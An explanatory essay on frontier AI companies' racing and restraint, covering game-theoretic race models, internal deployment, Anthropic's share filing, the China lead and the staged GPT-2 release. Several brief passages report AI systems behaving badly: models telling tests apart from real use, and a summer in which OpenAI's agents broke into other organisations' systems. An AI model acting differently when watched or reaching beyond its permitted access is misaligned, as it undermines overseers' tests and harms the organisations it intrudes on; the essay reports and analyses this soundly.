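# Can AI companies pair progress with responsibility? How industry norms have affected the pace of frontier AI

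## What pairing progress with responsibility means

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. Such models write software, answer expert questions in science and mathematics, and increasingly work as agents, pursuing a goal over many steps with little supervision. A small number of companies build them. Since 2019, many of those companies have said publicly that whoever makes AI more capable must also make it safe, and that a company can do both at once. They have backed this claim with voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law requires a company to make or keep. Some commitments concern what a company will test or publish. Others concern speed, and these are harder because a company that waits gives its rivals time to gain on it.

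The main American builders of frontier AI are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose laboratory Google DeepMind makes Gemini; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba compete with them. Nvidia sells the specialised chips on which much of the industry trains its models. Few others can afford to join, because developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts.

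### From training to release

To build a model, developers first collect an immense number of examples from across the internet and clean them. They can already remove material that contains dangerous knowledge at this stage. During pre-training, which takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, the model learns general patterns from the examples. Developers track the result by the pre-training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text after this stage (lower is better). In post-training, they reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't, alternating this with testing until they are satisfied with the results. Finally, they add other software, such as filters that block harmful requests and tools that let the model browse the web or run code, and deploy the system.

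A company can show restraint at three points along this path: before training, before internal use and before release.

Before training, an AI company can shrink, postpone or cancel a planned run. Only this choice keeps a capability from existing at all. People often confuse a pause with pacing. A pause is a complete but temporary stop to training more capable models. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

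A company can delay giving its own staff and systems access to a finished model. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Internal use can be risky because employees often work with "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and an internal system may have permission to change experimental code and launch training runs, which lets it help build its successor. Kwon and Casper quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on Claude "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Delaying internal use slows that process, but delaying only the public launch may not slow it at all. *Internal Deployment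 in the AI Act* (2025, updated 2026) notes that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appear to have been used inside their companies before public release.

A company can withhold a model from outsiders or release it in stages, starting with a few users or weaker versions. Outsiders can see this kind of restraint, and it protects them from misuse. Withholding a model also prevents rivals from training cheaper models on its outputs, a technique called distillation. But *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raised the possibility that companies will reduce external deployment for competitive gain. Withholding a model is therefore poor evidence of a slowdown if the company is using it to speed up its own research.

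### Why the duty falls on developers

The usual argument for making all this the companies' job begins with their role in causing the risks. A model that can help with a cyberattack exists because a company trained it, and whether a user gets that help depends on safeguards that the company chose and tested. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI "depend heavily on the choices made by the people ..." and also on the societies that govern it.

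The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop, safeguard and evaluate the most advanced models, and least about models that run only inside a company. Kwon and Casper compare this with other dangerous industries. Nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with real-time monitoring data, and drug companies submit detailed trial protocols to the regulator before they test anything, while AI companies mostly disclose what they choose to. One proposed remedy is the embedded evaluator, an outside safety assessor with continuing, employee-like access inside an AI company.

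The last premise is about timing. Governments face what the safety report calls an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may come first. Meanwhile, companies keep deciding what to train and launch. In the United States, President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 created a federal review of frontier models before release, but the review is voluntary, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* explains. California and New York enacted laws in 2025 that do cover internal use. Kwon and Casper read these laws as requiring summaries of risk, but not the underlying test data or any mechanism for independent verification.

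If developers create the risk, know most about it and decide before any regulator can, then they owe safety work in proportion to how capable their models are. A model that can find and exploit flaws in real software needs more testing and stronger safeguards than one that cannot. Companies put this idea into practice through a safety framework, a published document that sets out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it does when it finds them. A danger threshold in such a framework is a level of capability that requires stronger safeguards or a halt.

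The argument is sound, but companies sometimes draw more from it than it supports. A developer can know more about its models than anyone else and still not know enough. Models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, and good results before deployment do not reliably predict behaviour afterwards. The premise about timing holds only while regulators lag, and someone who accepts it could just as well conclude that governments should catch up. A developer with superior knowledge also judges its own conduct, and has commercial reasons to keep inconvenient findings private. Finally, the conclusion concerns how much safety work a company owes and does not settle how fast it may develop AI.

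### Full speed with a safety budget, or no faster than safety allows

Pairing progress with responsibility can mean that a company develops AI as fast as it can while spending heavily on safety, or that it develops AI no faster than its safety work allows. Amodei has publicly moved from the first view towards the second. In September 2026 he wrote that the risks require "not just investing in risk prevention" but also slowing the growth of capabilities so that prevention has time to keep up (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

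A made-up example shows when the two readings lead to different decisions. Suppose a company finishes a more capable model every four months but needs six months to understand and safeguard each one, working on one model at a time. The safety work ends six months after the first model is ready, but sixteen months after the sixth is ready. If more staff can cut the six months to four, money solves the problem and both readings lead to the same decision. But if the work takes six months however many people do it, because someone has to watch how a model behaves over time or invent a new method, the company can close the gap only by delaying its models. After a bad test result, a company following the first reading would hire more staff, while one following the second would delay the model.

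Most public statements don't make clear which meaning the speaker intends. On 29 September 2026, the heads of the big AI companies met at the White House to sign an accord on AI safety. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there, "Trust and innovation are not in conflict. Safety is how trust is earned." Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, called this the credo of the day. People who want full speed and people who want pacing could both have applauded it. Two weeks earlier, Huang had said that panic over AI creates a false choice (The Straits Times, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks*, 2026). He may well be right over a long enough period, since customers and voters do turn away from products they distrust. But on the stricter reading, trust and innovation do conflict in the short run, because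 earning trust sometimes delays innovation by months.

### Four positions

Amodei argues that a careful company lowers the risk from its own models and also starts a race to the top, in which one company's responsible practices push its rivals to adopt them. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because, in his view, authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and companies can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He concedes that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead accelerates the whole field. He concludes that Anthropic's record "validates the overall strategy", but an outsider would want to check this because he is judging his own company. By late 2026 he no longer relied on example alone and was also asking for legislation.

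Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", so "we must coordinate to slow down the race". He was commenting on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, which describes each company and country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. That pressure can produce a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts safety work because its rivals might. Others who see the same problem put more weight on law than on agreement between companies. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* that voluntary commitments are a start, but real safety will take enforceable standards and independent oversight.

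Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants frontier AI development to stop. He and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody can control an AI far more intelligent than humans with anything like present methods. If they are right, safety budgets and staged releases hardly matter, because careful and careless companies would reach the same outcome. The remedy would be an international agreement that forbids the work until someone can do it safely. Supporters of such agreements acknowledge that the world would forgo useful capabilities, the United States would give up its lead, investors would lose money, and the controls could open some paths to authoritarian abuse, but they think the race is worse. On 11 July 2026 protesters marched past the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind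 behind a banner reading "Stop the AI race".

Huang considers speed the responsible course. He wants AI developed "as fast as we can", in the words of CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*. He argues that safety comes from technical progress, according to The Korea Daily's *Jensen Huang — AI Safety and Development Must Accelerate Together* (2026). He reasons that ChatGPT makes up fewer facts than it used to because the technology improved, much as cars gained automatic emergency braking while their engines got better. He thinks people may slow themselves down but should not impose that on others. He objects to slowing the technology itself, but he accepts holding back a product before release. If it isn't ready, he says, "just hold it back", as Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO draws line on AI safety after alarming incidents*. He also favours outside auditors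 and review boards, and would stop supplying a customer who builds unsafe AI, according to Dina (2026) in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he would cut off customers*. Trump, who has Huang among his advisers, has made a geopolitical case for speed, urging unfettered development to outpace China and feed the American economy, as The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026) describes. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in speed, since it sells more chips when AI companies train more.

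Huang's car comparison works for errors but much less well for misuse. A model that makes fewer mistakes is safer for someone asking about a medicine, but it is also more useful to someone planning an attack. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because advances in capability meant they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

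Much of this disagreement is factual. Amodei and Yudkowsky disagree about whether anyone can safely build AI far beyond human ability, and no event so far can settle that. Amodei and Gao are closer (Amodei signed the same statement), and they disagree mostly about how much a good example can influence other companies before rules are needed to back it up. How rivals responded each time a company held back is evidence on that question.

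### One careful company and the frontier

A company can handle its own models responsibly and still leave the world's exposure to AI risk almost unchanged, because it does not control the frontier. Suppose the leading company is four months ahead and waits for six. If its nearest rival keeps going, the next level of capability arrives at most four months late, and from a company that did not wait. If the careful company was in second place, its waiting does not delay the frontier at all. Waiting can also help indirectly, since rivals may copy the precaution or go without a model they would have learned from, but the company cannot guarantee either effect.

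Industry-wide responsibility therefore requires a company to do more than manage its own models well. The company must also make its restraint visible and checkable, so that rivals can match it without relying on trust, and support rules that would bind it along with the others. Success has to be judged across the industry too, because the least careful capable company can cause the industry to fail even if every other company's models do no harm.

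Four questions follow, to put to each promise or delay:

- Who was bound? A pledge by one company, an agreement among six and a law place different limits on the frontier, and a promise about release leaves training and internal use free.
- What did keeping the promise cost? Revenue, computing time or a lost lead are signs that a company gave something up. A promise that cost nothing may only describe what the company meant to do anyway.
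- What was delayed, and by how long? A later launch, a later start of internal use and a later training run are different delays, and sometimes nothing moved except the announcement.
- What happened when a rival did not follow? The company could hold to its promise and fall behind, or rewrite the promise, or find that customers and governments brought the rival round.

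## Why companies that favour caution keep racing

The benefit of slowing down depends on what a company's rivals do. If they slow down too, everyone gets safer AI and no company falls behind. If they carry on, the careful company loses customers and staff, and the world is hardly any safer. So a company can sincerely prefer a slower industry and still develop AI as fast as it can. Theorists worked out much of this logic before the companies had significant revenue.

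### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team also chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first and takes everything. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

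A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, μ, measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 1, the largest possible gap in skill between two teams equals the gain from dropping every precaution.

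Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, there are n teams, and none knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s and losing to an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and the extra risk of ε in those cases reduces its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en). If this value is 1 or more, every team takes full precautions.

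With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams the figure is 80%. The paper also solves the race for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that all know everyone's. Its formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
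|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Risk falls when teams are less hostile to each other and when skill matters more. Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win a race with more teams.

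Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. In that case, the leading team's safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity, which is how much a team minds losing. The runner-up can overtake only by being less careful than the leader by the full size of the gap. When the leader is at this safety level, the added danger cancels out what the runner-up would gain by winning. The leader's safety level therefore equals its lead at full enmity, and is twice its lead if it minds losing only half as much.

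Today's industry is close to the public version, since companies advertise their test scores at every launch. More secrecy might help, but Armstrong and colleagues point out that it can also get in the way of the trust that agreements need. Ideally, companies would show each other how careful they are without revealing how capable they are.

The race model is deliberately harsh, with one finishing line and no customers, courts or regulators. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, pointed out that AI might be a race without an end, in which companies simply try to stay ahead. They also noted that latecomers in many industries do better than pioneers, because they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Companies have little reason to cut corners to be first if it brings them little advantage.

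### When caution pays

Askell and colleagues treat responsible development as a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off if they cooperated but each expects to gain by defecting. Cooperating means maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety, and companies can still compete over everything else. They argue that drug companies, which also profit from being first, don't race to the bottom because regulation, liability and customers have made safety failures expensive. These pressures are weaker in AI, because buyers can't judge how safe a model is, many of the people it might harm never bought it, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

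Their general condition for cooperation is easiest to see with made-up numbers. Suppose two companies each choose to be cautious or to race. The table gives one company's payoff, and its rival faces the same choice.

| | Rival is cautious | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company is cautious | 10 | 0 |
| Company races | 8 | 4 |

Let p be the company's estimate of the chance that its rival will be cautious. Caution is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 8p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 4p. Caution is better only if 10p > 4 + 4p, or p > 2/3. At even odds, caution is worth 5 and racing is worth 6, so two companies that both want the 10 will both race and get 4. Serious doubts about each other are enough to cause this, even if neither company is greedy.

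If beating a cautious rival to market is worth 12 instead of 8, racing is worth 4 + 8p, which is more than 10p at every possible p. Even a company that is certain its rival will be cautious does better by racing, getting 12 instead of 10. Game theorists call this version a Prisoner's Dilemma. They call the version with the 8 a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all hold their positions.

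Commitments and verification serve different purposes in the two games. In the Stag Hunt, they only need to give each company reason to believe that the other will be cautious. If an evaluator working inside the rival raises the company's estimate of that chance from 50% to 80%, the expected payoff is 8 for caution and 7.2 for racing, so the company slows down without any threat. Two such companies will keep a promise to be cautious if each believes the other will, because neither gains by breaking it while the other keeps it.

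In the Prisoner's Dilemma, learning that a rival will be cautious doesn't give a company a reason to be cautious too, so a promise of caution needs a penalty for breaking it. A fine of 3 for racing cuts the payoffs from racing from 12 to 9 and from 4 to 1, which makes caution the better choice whenever p is above 1/2. A fine of 5 makes caution the better choice whatever the rival does. Verification is still necessary, but its purpose is now to catch companies that owe the fine. If inspectors catch only half the offenders, the fine has to be twice as large to have the same effect.

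Repeated rounds can deter racing as a fine would. If each company responds to the other's racing by racing in every later round, the first to race gains 2 once and loses 6 in each round after that. The companies can therefore sustain caution as long as the chance of another round is at least 1/4. Askell and colleagues agree that repeated games are easier to solve, but they warn that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a single round. A company that expects recursive self-improvement to settle the race within a year or two has little reason to fear later retaliation.

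They identify five conditions that favour cooperation, and each corresponds to a number in the example:

- **High trust:** a higher p.
- **Shared upside:** a larger reward for joint caution, the 10.
- **Low exposure:** a smaller loss for the company that is cautious alone, which means a number higher than 0.
- **Low advantage:** a smaller prize for racing past a cautious rival, the 8 or the 12.
- **Shared downside:** a worse result when everybody races, which means a number lower than 4.

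In the Stag Hunt, raising the payoff for a cautious company that gets left behind from 0 to 3 lowers the necessary trust from 2/3 to 1/3. Lowering the payoff for a joint race from 4 to 1 has the same effect. Convincing both companies that a joint race is dangerous therefore works as well as protecting the one that gets left behind.

People who disagree about AI policy often disagree about what numbers to put in the table. Yudkowsky would presumably put the same catastrophe in every cell where either company races. A cautious company would then lose nothing by slowing down, so slowing down makes sense if there is any chance that its rival will too. Huang would put a high number where both companies race, because he thinks progress itself makes AI safer.

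Both games simplify the real situation. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that caution comes in degrees, that a company can spend too little on safety by mistake, and that the two sides may disagree about whether one of them has broken an agreement. Competition law is another obstacle. It exists to stop companies from colluding at their customers' expense, and an agreement to develop products more slowly could look like collusion. Amodei writes that some forms of coordination on pace are legally difficult and would need government support.

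Older industries offer some evidence on penalties. Askell and colleagues compare Responsible Care, a self-regulation programme in the American chemicals industry, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which nuclear operators inspect one another. The nuclear scheme has the better reputation, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can impose meaningful sanctions. No such regulator enforced OpenAI's 2018 promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most work). Such a promise could reduce hostility between companies if rivals believed it.

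### Money, shares and staff

Anthropic's accounts give some idea of what a place at the frontier is worth. They became public in autumn 2026 in its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. Revenue in the third quarter was about $17 billion, nearly 50% more than in the previous quarter, but growth had slowed. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an AI commentator's close reading of the filing, attributes the slowdown mainly to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its rivals'. Users disliked several Claude releases, and OpenAI's Astra impressed people. If that is right, falling behind for a few months costs billions of dollars.

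Mowshowitz counted roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. After Anthropic amended the filing in November, Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reported about $895 billion in future spending commitments of all kinds. That is around thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company can meet its commitments only if it keeps growing fast. By Mowshowitz's count, it has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion, so it could survive a delay of some months. But a delay would put its rank at risk, and with it the growth that the commitments assume.

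In Mowshowitz's reading, recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company tells investors that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this. In October, he also concluded that Anthropic would not pace itself alone. A month later, the company announced some first steps of its own.

Stock-market listings add to the pressure to race. On 1 June 2026, Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft filing to go public (Anthropic, 2026). According to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*, analysts thought that listing before OpenAI could be decisive, because investors might not have the appetite for two such offerings at once. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the filing includes a rare warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

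Shareholders will find it hard to order Anthropic to hurry. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its owners' financial interests against a stated public purpose, here the responsible development of advanced AI. A company that the founders control will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake generally chooses the majority of the board. The founders' votes can't stop investors from paying less for the shares, however, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some might do so because of the public-benefit status. A lower share price makes raising money more expensive and leaves employees' shares worth less.

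Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2026 that the company would not go public that year because, "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment". *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that he wanted OpenAI to be free to make decisions that were not obviously good for its business or its shareholders. A listing could have valued the company at $1 trillion, so the decision looks like an expensive act of restraint.

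The delay probably cost OpenAI much less than that. The New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was already leaning towards listing in 2027, and that a leading consideration was the listing of Musk's SpaceX, whose shares jumped, then quickly tumbled. Ma adds that markets were choppy in June and remained so in September. Altman may well have meant what he said about safety, but market conditions also favoured waiting. The decision bound only OpenAI, and it delayed a share sale without holding back any model. Anthropic went ahead with its own filing.

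Skilled people are scarce, and Askell and colleagues list early access to talent among the advantages of being first. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta, then trying to catch up, had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A company that falls behind must either pay such sums or lose researchers to companies with better models and more chips. Researchers can also leave in protest. In September 2026 one who had previously worked at OpenAI publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly.

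### China and the size of the lead

American companies could in principle agree among themselves to end their race, or ask Congress to end it. Many people in the industry object that China would then overtake the United States. Anthropic's May policy paper, *2028* (2026), called it essential for the US and its allies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments, because AI would soon be powerful enough to repress citizens on an unprecedented scale and change the balance of power between nations. Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that by July the company was warning that Chinese rivals were closing the gap fast through unauthorised distillation.

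Amodei writes that pacing within democracies "will be limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian states, above all China (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). If the Americans slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will pull ahead. Armstrong and colleagues reached a similar result for a race with public capabilities, where the caution of a leader that regards losing as a disaster can't exceed its lead.

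*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research group Forethought, puts the US lead over China at only a few months of research and development. Amodei hopes that slowing down could allow "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability. A delay that long would outlast the US lead, so either China has to slow down as well or the US needs another kind of advantage.

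Parrack thinks the US has a lead over China that it could partly give up, because it has about nine times as much AI computing power. A leading American laboratory has perhaps 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes its research only about 1.9 times as fast, since adding chips and parallel experiments brings diminishing returns. The US could therefore use some of its lead on safety and security and still match China's speed. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the US could run about nine times as many AI workers. Parrack adds that a lead is worth little while foreign spies can steal the models, and that pacing would give laboratories time to tighten their security. Pacing might not even slow them much, given that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

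This is the strongest national-security argument for pacing, but it relies on rough conversions from chips to research speed and on export controls keeping advanced chips out of China. Parrack also suggests that China could pool its compute while American companies kept theirs separate. The nine-to-one ratio would then overstate how much compute any single American project could use.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. In the race model, he is arguing for a lower e. Somebody who thinks a temporary Chinese lead would be bad but survivable can accept a longer slowdown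 with the same US lead. Beijing dismissed Amodei's plan, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

The threat from China explains less about why American companies race each other. If a rule bound all of them, they could slow down together and use up some of the country's lead over China. A company that slows down alone has only its lead over its nearest rival to use, and that rival may be another company in San Francisco.

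### Did competition cut safety work?

The best-known evidence of an AI company putting products ahead of safety comes from OpenAI, though some of it is now old. In July 2023 the company set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that the team never got anything close to that share and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned that month and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up the team and moved its remaining members to other teams, and Leike joined Anthropic.

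OpenAI pledged its safety team a fifth of the chips the company had in mid-2023. It has since bought far more, so the pledge has covered a smaller share of its chips each year. OpenAI may well use more than the pledged amount for safety today. But the team needed the chips in 2023 and 2024, when OpenAI also needed them for its products, and no outsider could check who was getting them.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, whereas some people testing newer models got only days. The newspaper's sources blamed the pressure to release quickly and keep up with competitors. OpenAI answered that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. This is a reasonable but partial defence. Automation can do weeks of manual testing in an afternoon, but one GPT-4 tester told the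 newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing.

Both stories rely largely on anonymous insiders, and neither separates the effect of competition from a company's ordinary desire to grow. But they do fit the theory, because when chips and time were scarce, safety work that outsiders couldn't see lost priority.

More recent evidence is mixed. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but OpenAI halted training and cancelled a release, and Altman told Fortune that the company had discussed pausing at new levels of capability. Those stops followed a summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems. In the game's terms, the break-ins gave the company new evidence of how bad the result of racing could be.

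### The race to the top

Amodei's answer to these pressures is the race to the top, by which he means using "market-like forces" to spread responsible practices, so that competition rewards safety work as well as constraining it. He does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei's main example is hiring. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When one accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. "Almost without fail", he says, other companies become much more interested in X after a few candidates do this. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. Rivals can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the whole industry. He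 compares these effects to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and thinks people underestimate them because they happen bit by bit and out of sight.

In the two-company Prisoner's Dilemma, racing past a cautious rival yields 12. If recruits and customers reward a cautious company with an extra 3, joint caution yields 13 and caution against a racing rival yields 3. Caution then becomes the better choice whenever p is above 1/2, as it did with a fine of 3. So this mechanism can work in principle if the reward is large enough.

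Amodei supports this claim mostly with his own experience. His account of hiring is plausible, and Leike's move shows that a senior safety researcher will change companies. But the conversations Amodei describes were private, and he doesn't name the practices that spread this way or the companies that adopted them.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators. Within nine hours, Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the general direction of Amodei's plan, and on the 29th the White House accord advocated similar steps for the whole industry. Support spread remarkably fast, but it came after months of alarming incidents and just before congressional elections, when legislators were demanding action. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms.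 The other companies may have acted because they feared Congress, and chosen this remedy because of Anthropic's example.

Customers and investors don't always reward restraint, either. Anthropic's limits on military uses of Claude led to a long dispute with the Pentagon in 2026, and its shares may also trade at a discount because of the same kind of conduct. Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. After reading the S-1, Mowshowitz thought the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, at least in front of investors. Both accounts can be true, since a company has reasons to emphasise its sacrifices to recruits and its growth to shareholders.

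The most serious objection, which Amodei concedes, is that a company in the lead accelerates the whole field. A careful company that wants influence has to build models as good as anyone's, which gives its rivals a reason to speed up. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, an extra team usually makes disaster more likely, and Anthropic's founders created one when they left OpenAI. But all the teams in that model have the same motives and none can persuade another to be more careful, so it can't be used to determine whether Anthropic has made disaster more likely. The net effect depends on whether Anthropic has made its rivals safer by more than it has made them faster, and nobody has measured that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

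How easily a practice spreads also depends on what it requires of a company. Letting in a few evaluators means giving up some secrecy and spending little money, so modest pressure from recruits or the press may be enough to persuade a company to do it. Waiting several months to train the next model can cost billions of dollars and lower a company's place in the rankings, and a rival that also waits faces the same losses. Under Amodei's September plan, Anthropic let in evaluators immediately, without waiting for other companies, but would limit its pace only once the industry could agree on limits.

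## Holding back a finished model: GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude Mythos in 2026

A company that withholds a finished model gives up sales, but it can still use the model internally and train the next one. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic did it with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who helped write OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, later co-founded Anthropic.

### GPT-2 in four stages

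GPT-2 could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, produce faked or abusive social media posts, and automate spam and phishing.

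OpenAI called the decision "an experiment" and said it wasn't sure it was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. In May it switched to a staged release, with a larger version at each step.

| 2019 | Parameters | Released alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper |
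| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, for research on detection and bias |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release, and a template contract for sharing models with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

Between stages of the release, OpenAI gave four research groups access to the larger versions of GPT-2. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of its text out of 10, and the average score rose from 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version to 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI cited the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute adapted GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, showing that extremists could do the same. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company thought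 a working system would probably need to catch at least 99.9%.

Misuse of GPT-2 was possible and hard to detect, but OpenAI found hardly anyone attempting it. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI monitored forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. Some people there discussed misusing the model, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of the launch had prompted it, so OpenAI's warning may have drawn some of the attention it was meant to guard against. They also acknowledged that they could not rule out work on misuse by governments or sophisticated criminals.

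According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, many machine-learning researchers saw OpenAI's announcement from the start as a deliberate effort to create hype, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed it. Sam Bowman of New York University said in Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* that withholding the model "slows down the research community without actually having a real long-term safety impact". The digital-rights group EFF objected that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without backing them up, whether or not it was right to withhold the model. But The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research could progress sustainably only if researchers considered how their releases could be misused.

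Outsiders can't determine OpenAI's motives for holding back GPT-2. The decision brought the company attention, but OpenAI also spent months negotiating with outside researchers and published results that made its original fears look overstated, neither of which a publicity stunt would have required.

### How long the withholding worked

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters. The same month, two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling released their own 1.5-billion-parameter version. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost of training it at about $50,000 in cloud computing. They reasoned that their work wasn't unique and that researchers needed such models to detect machine-written text.

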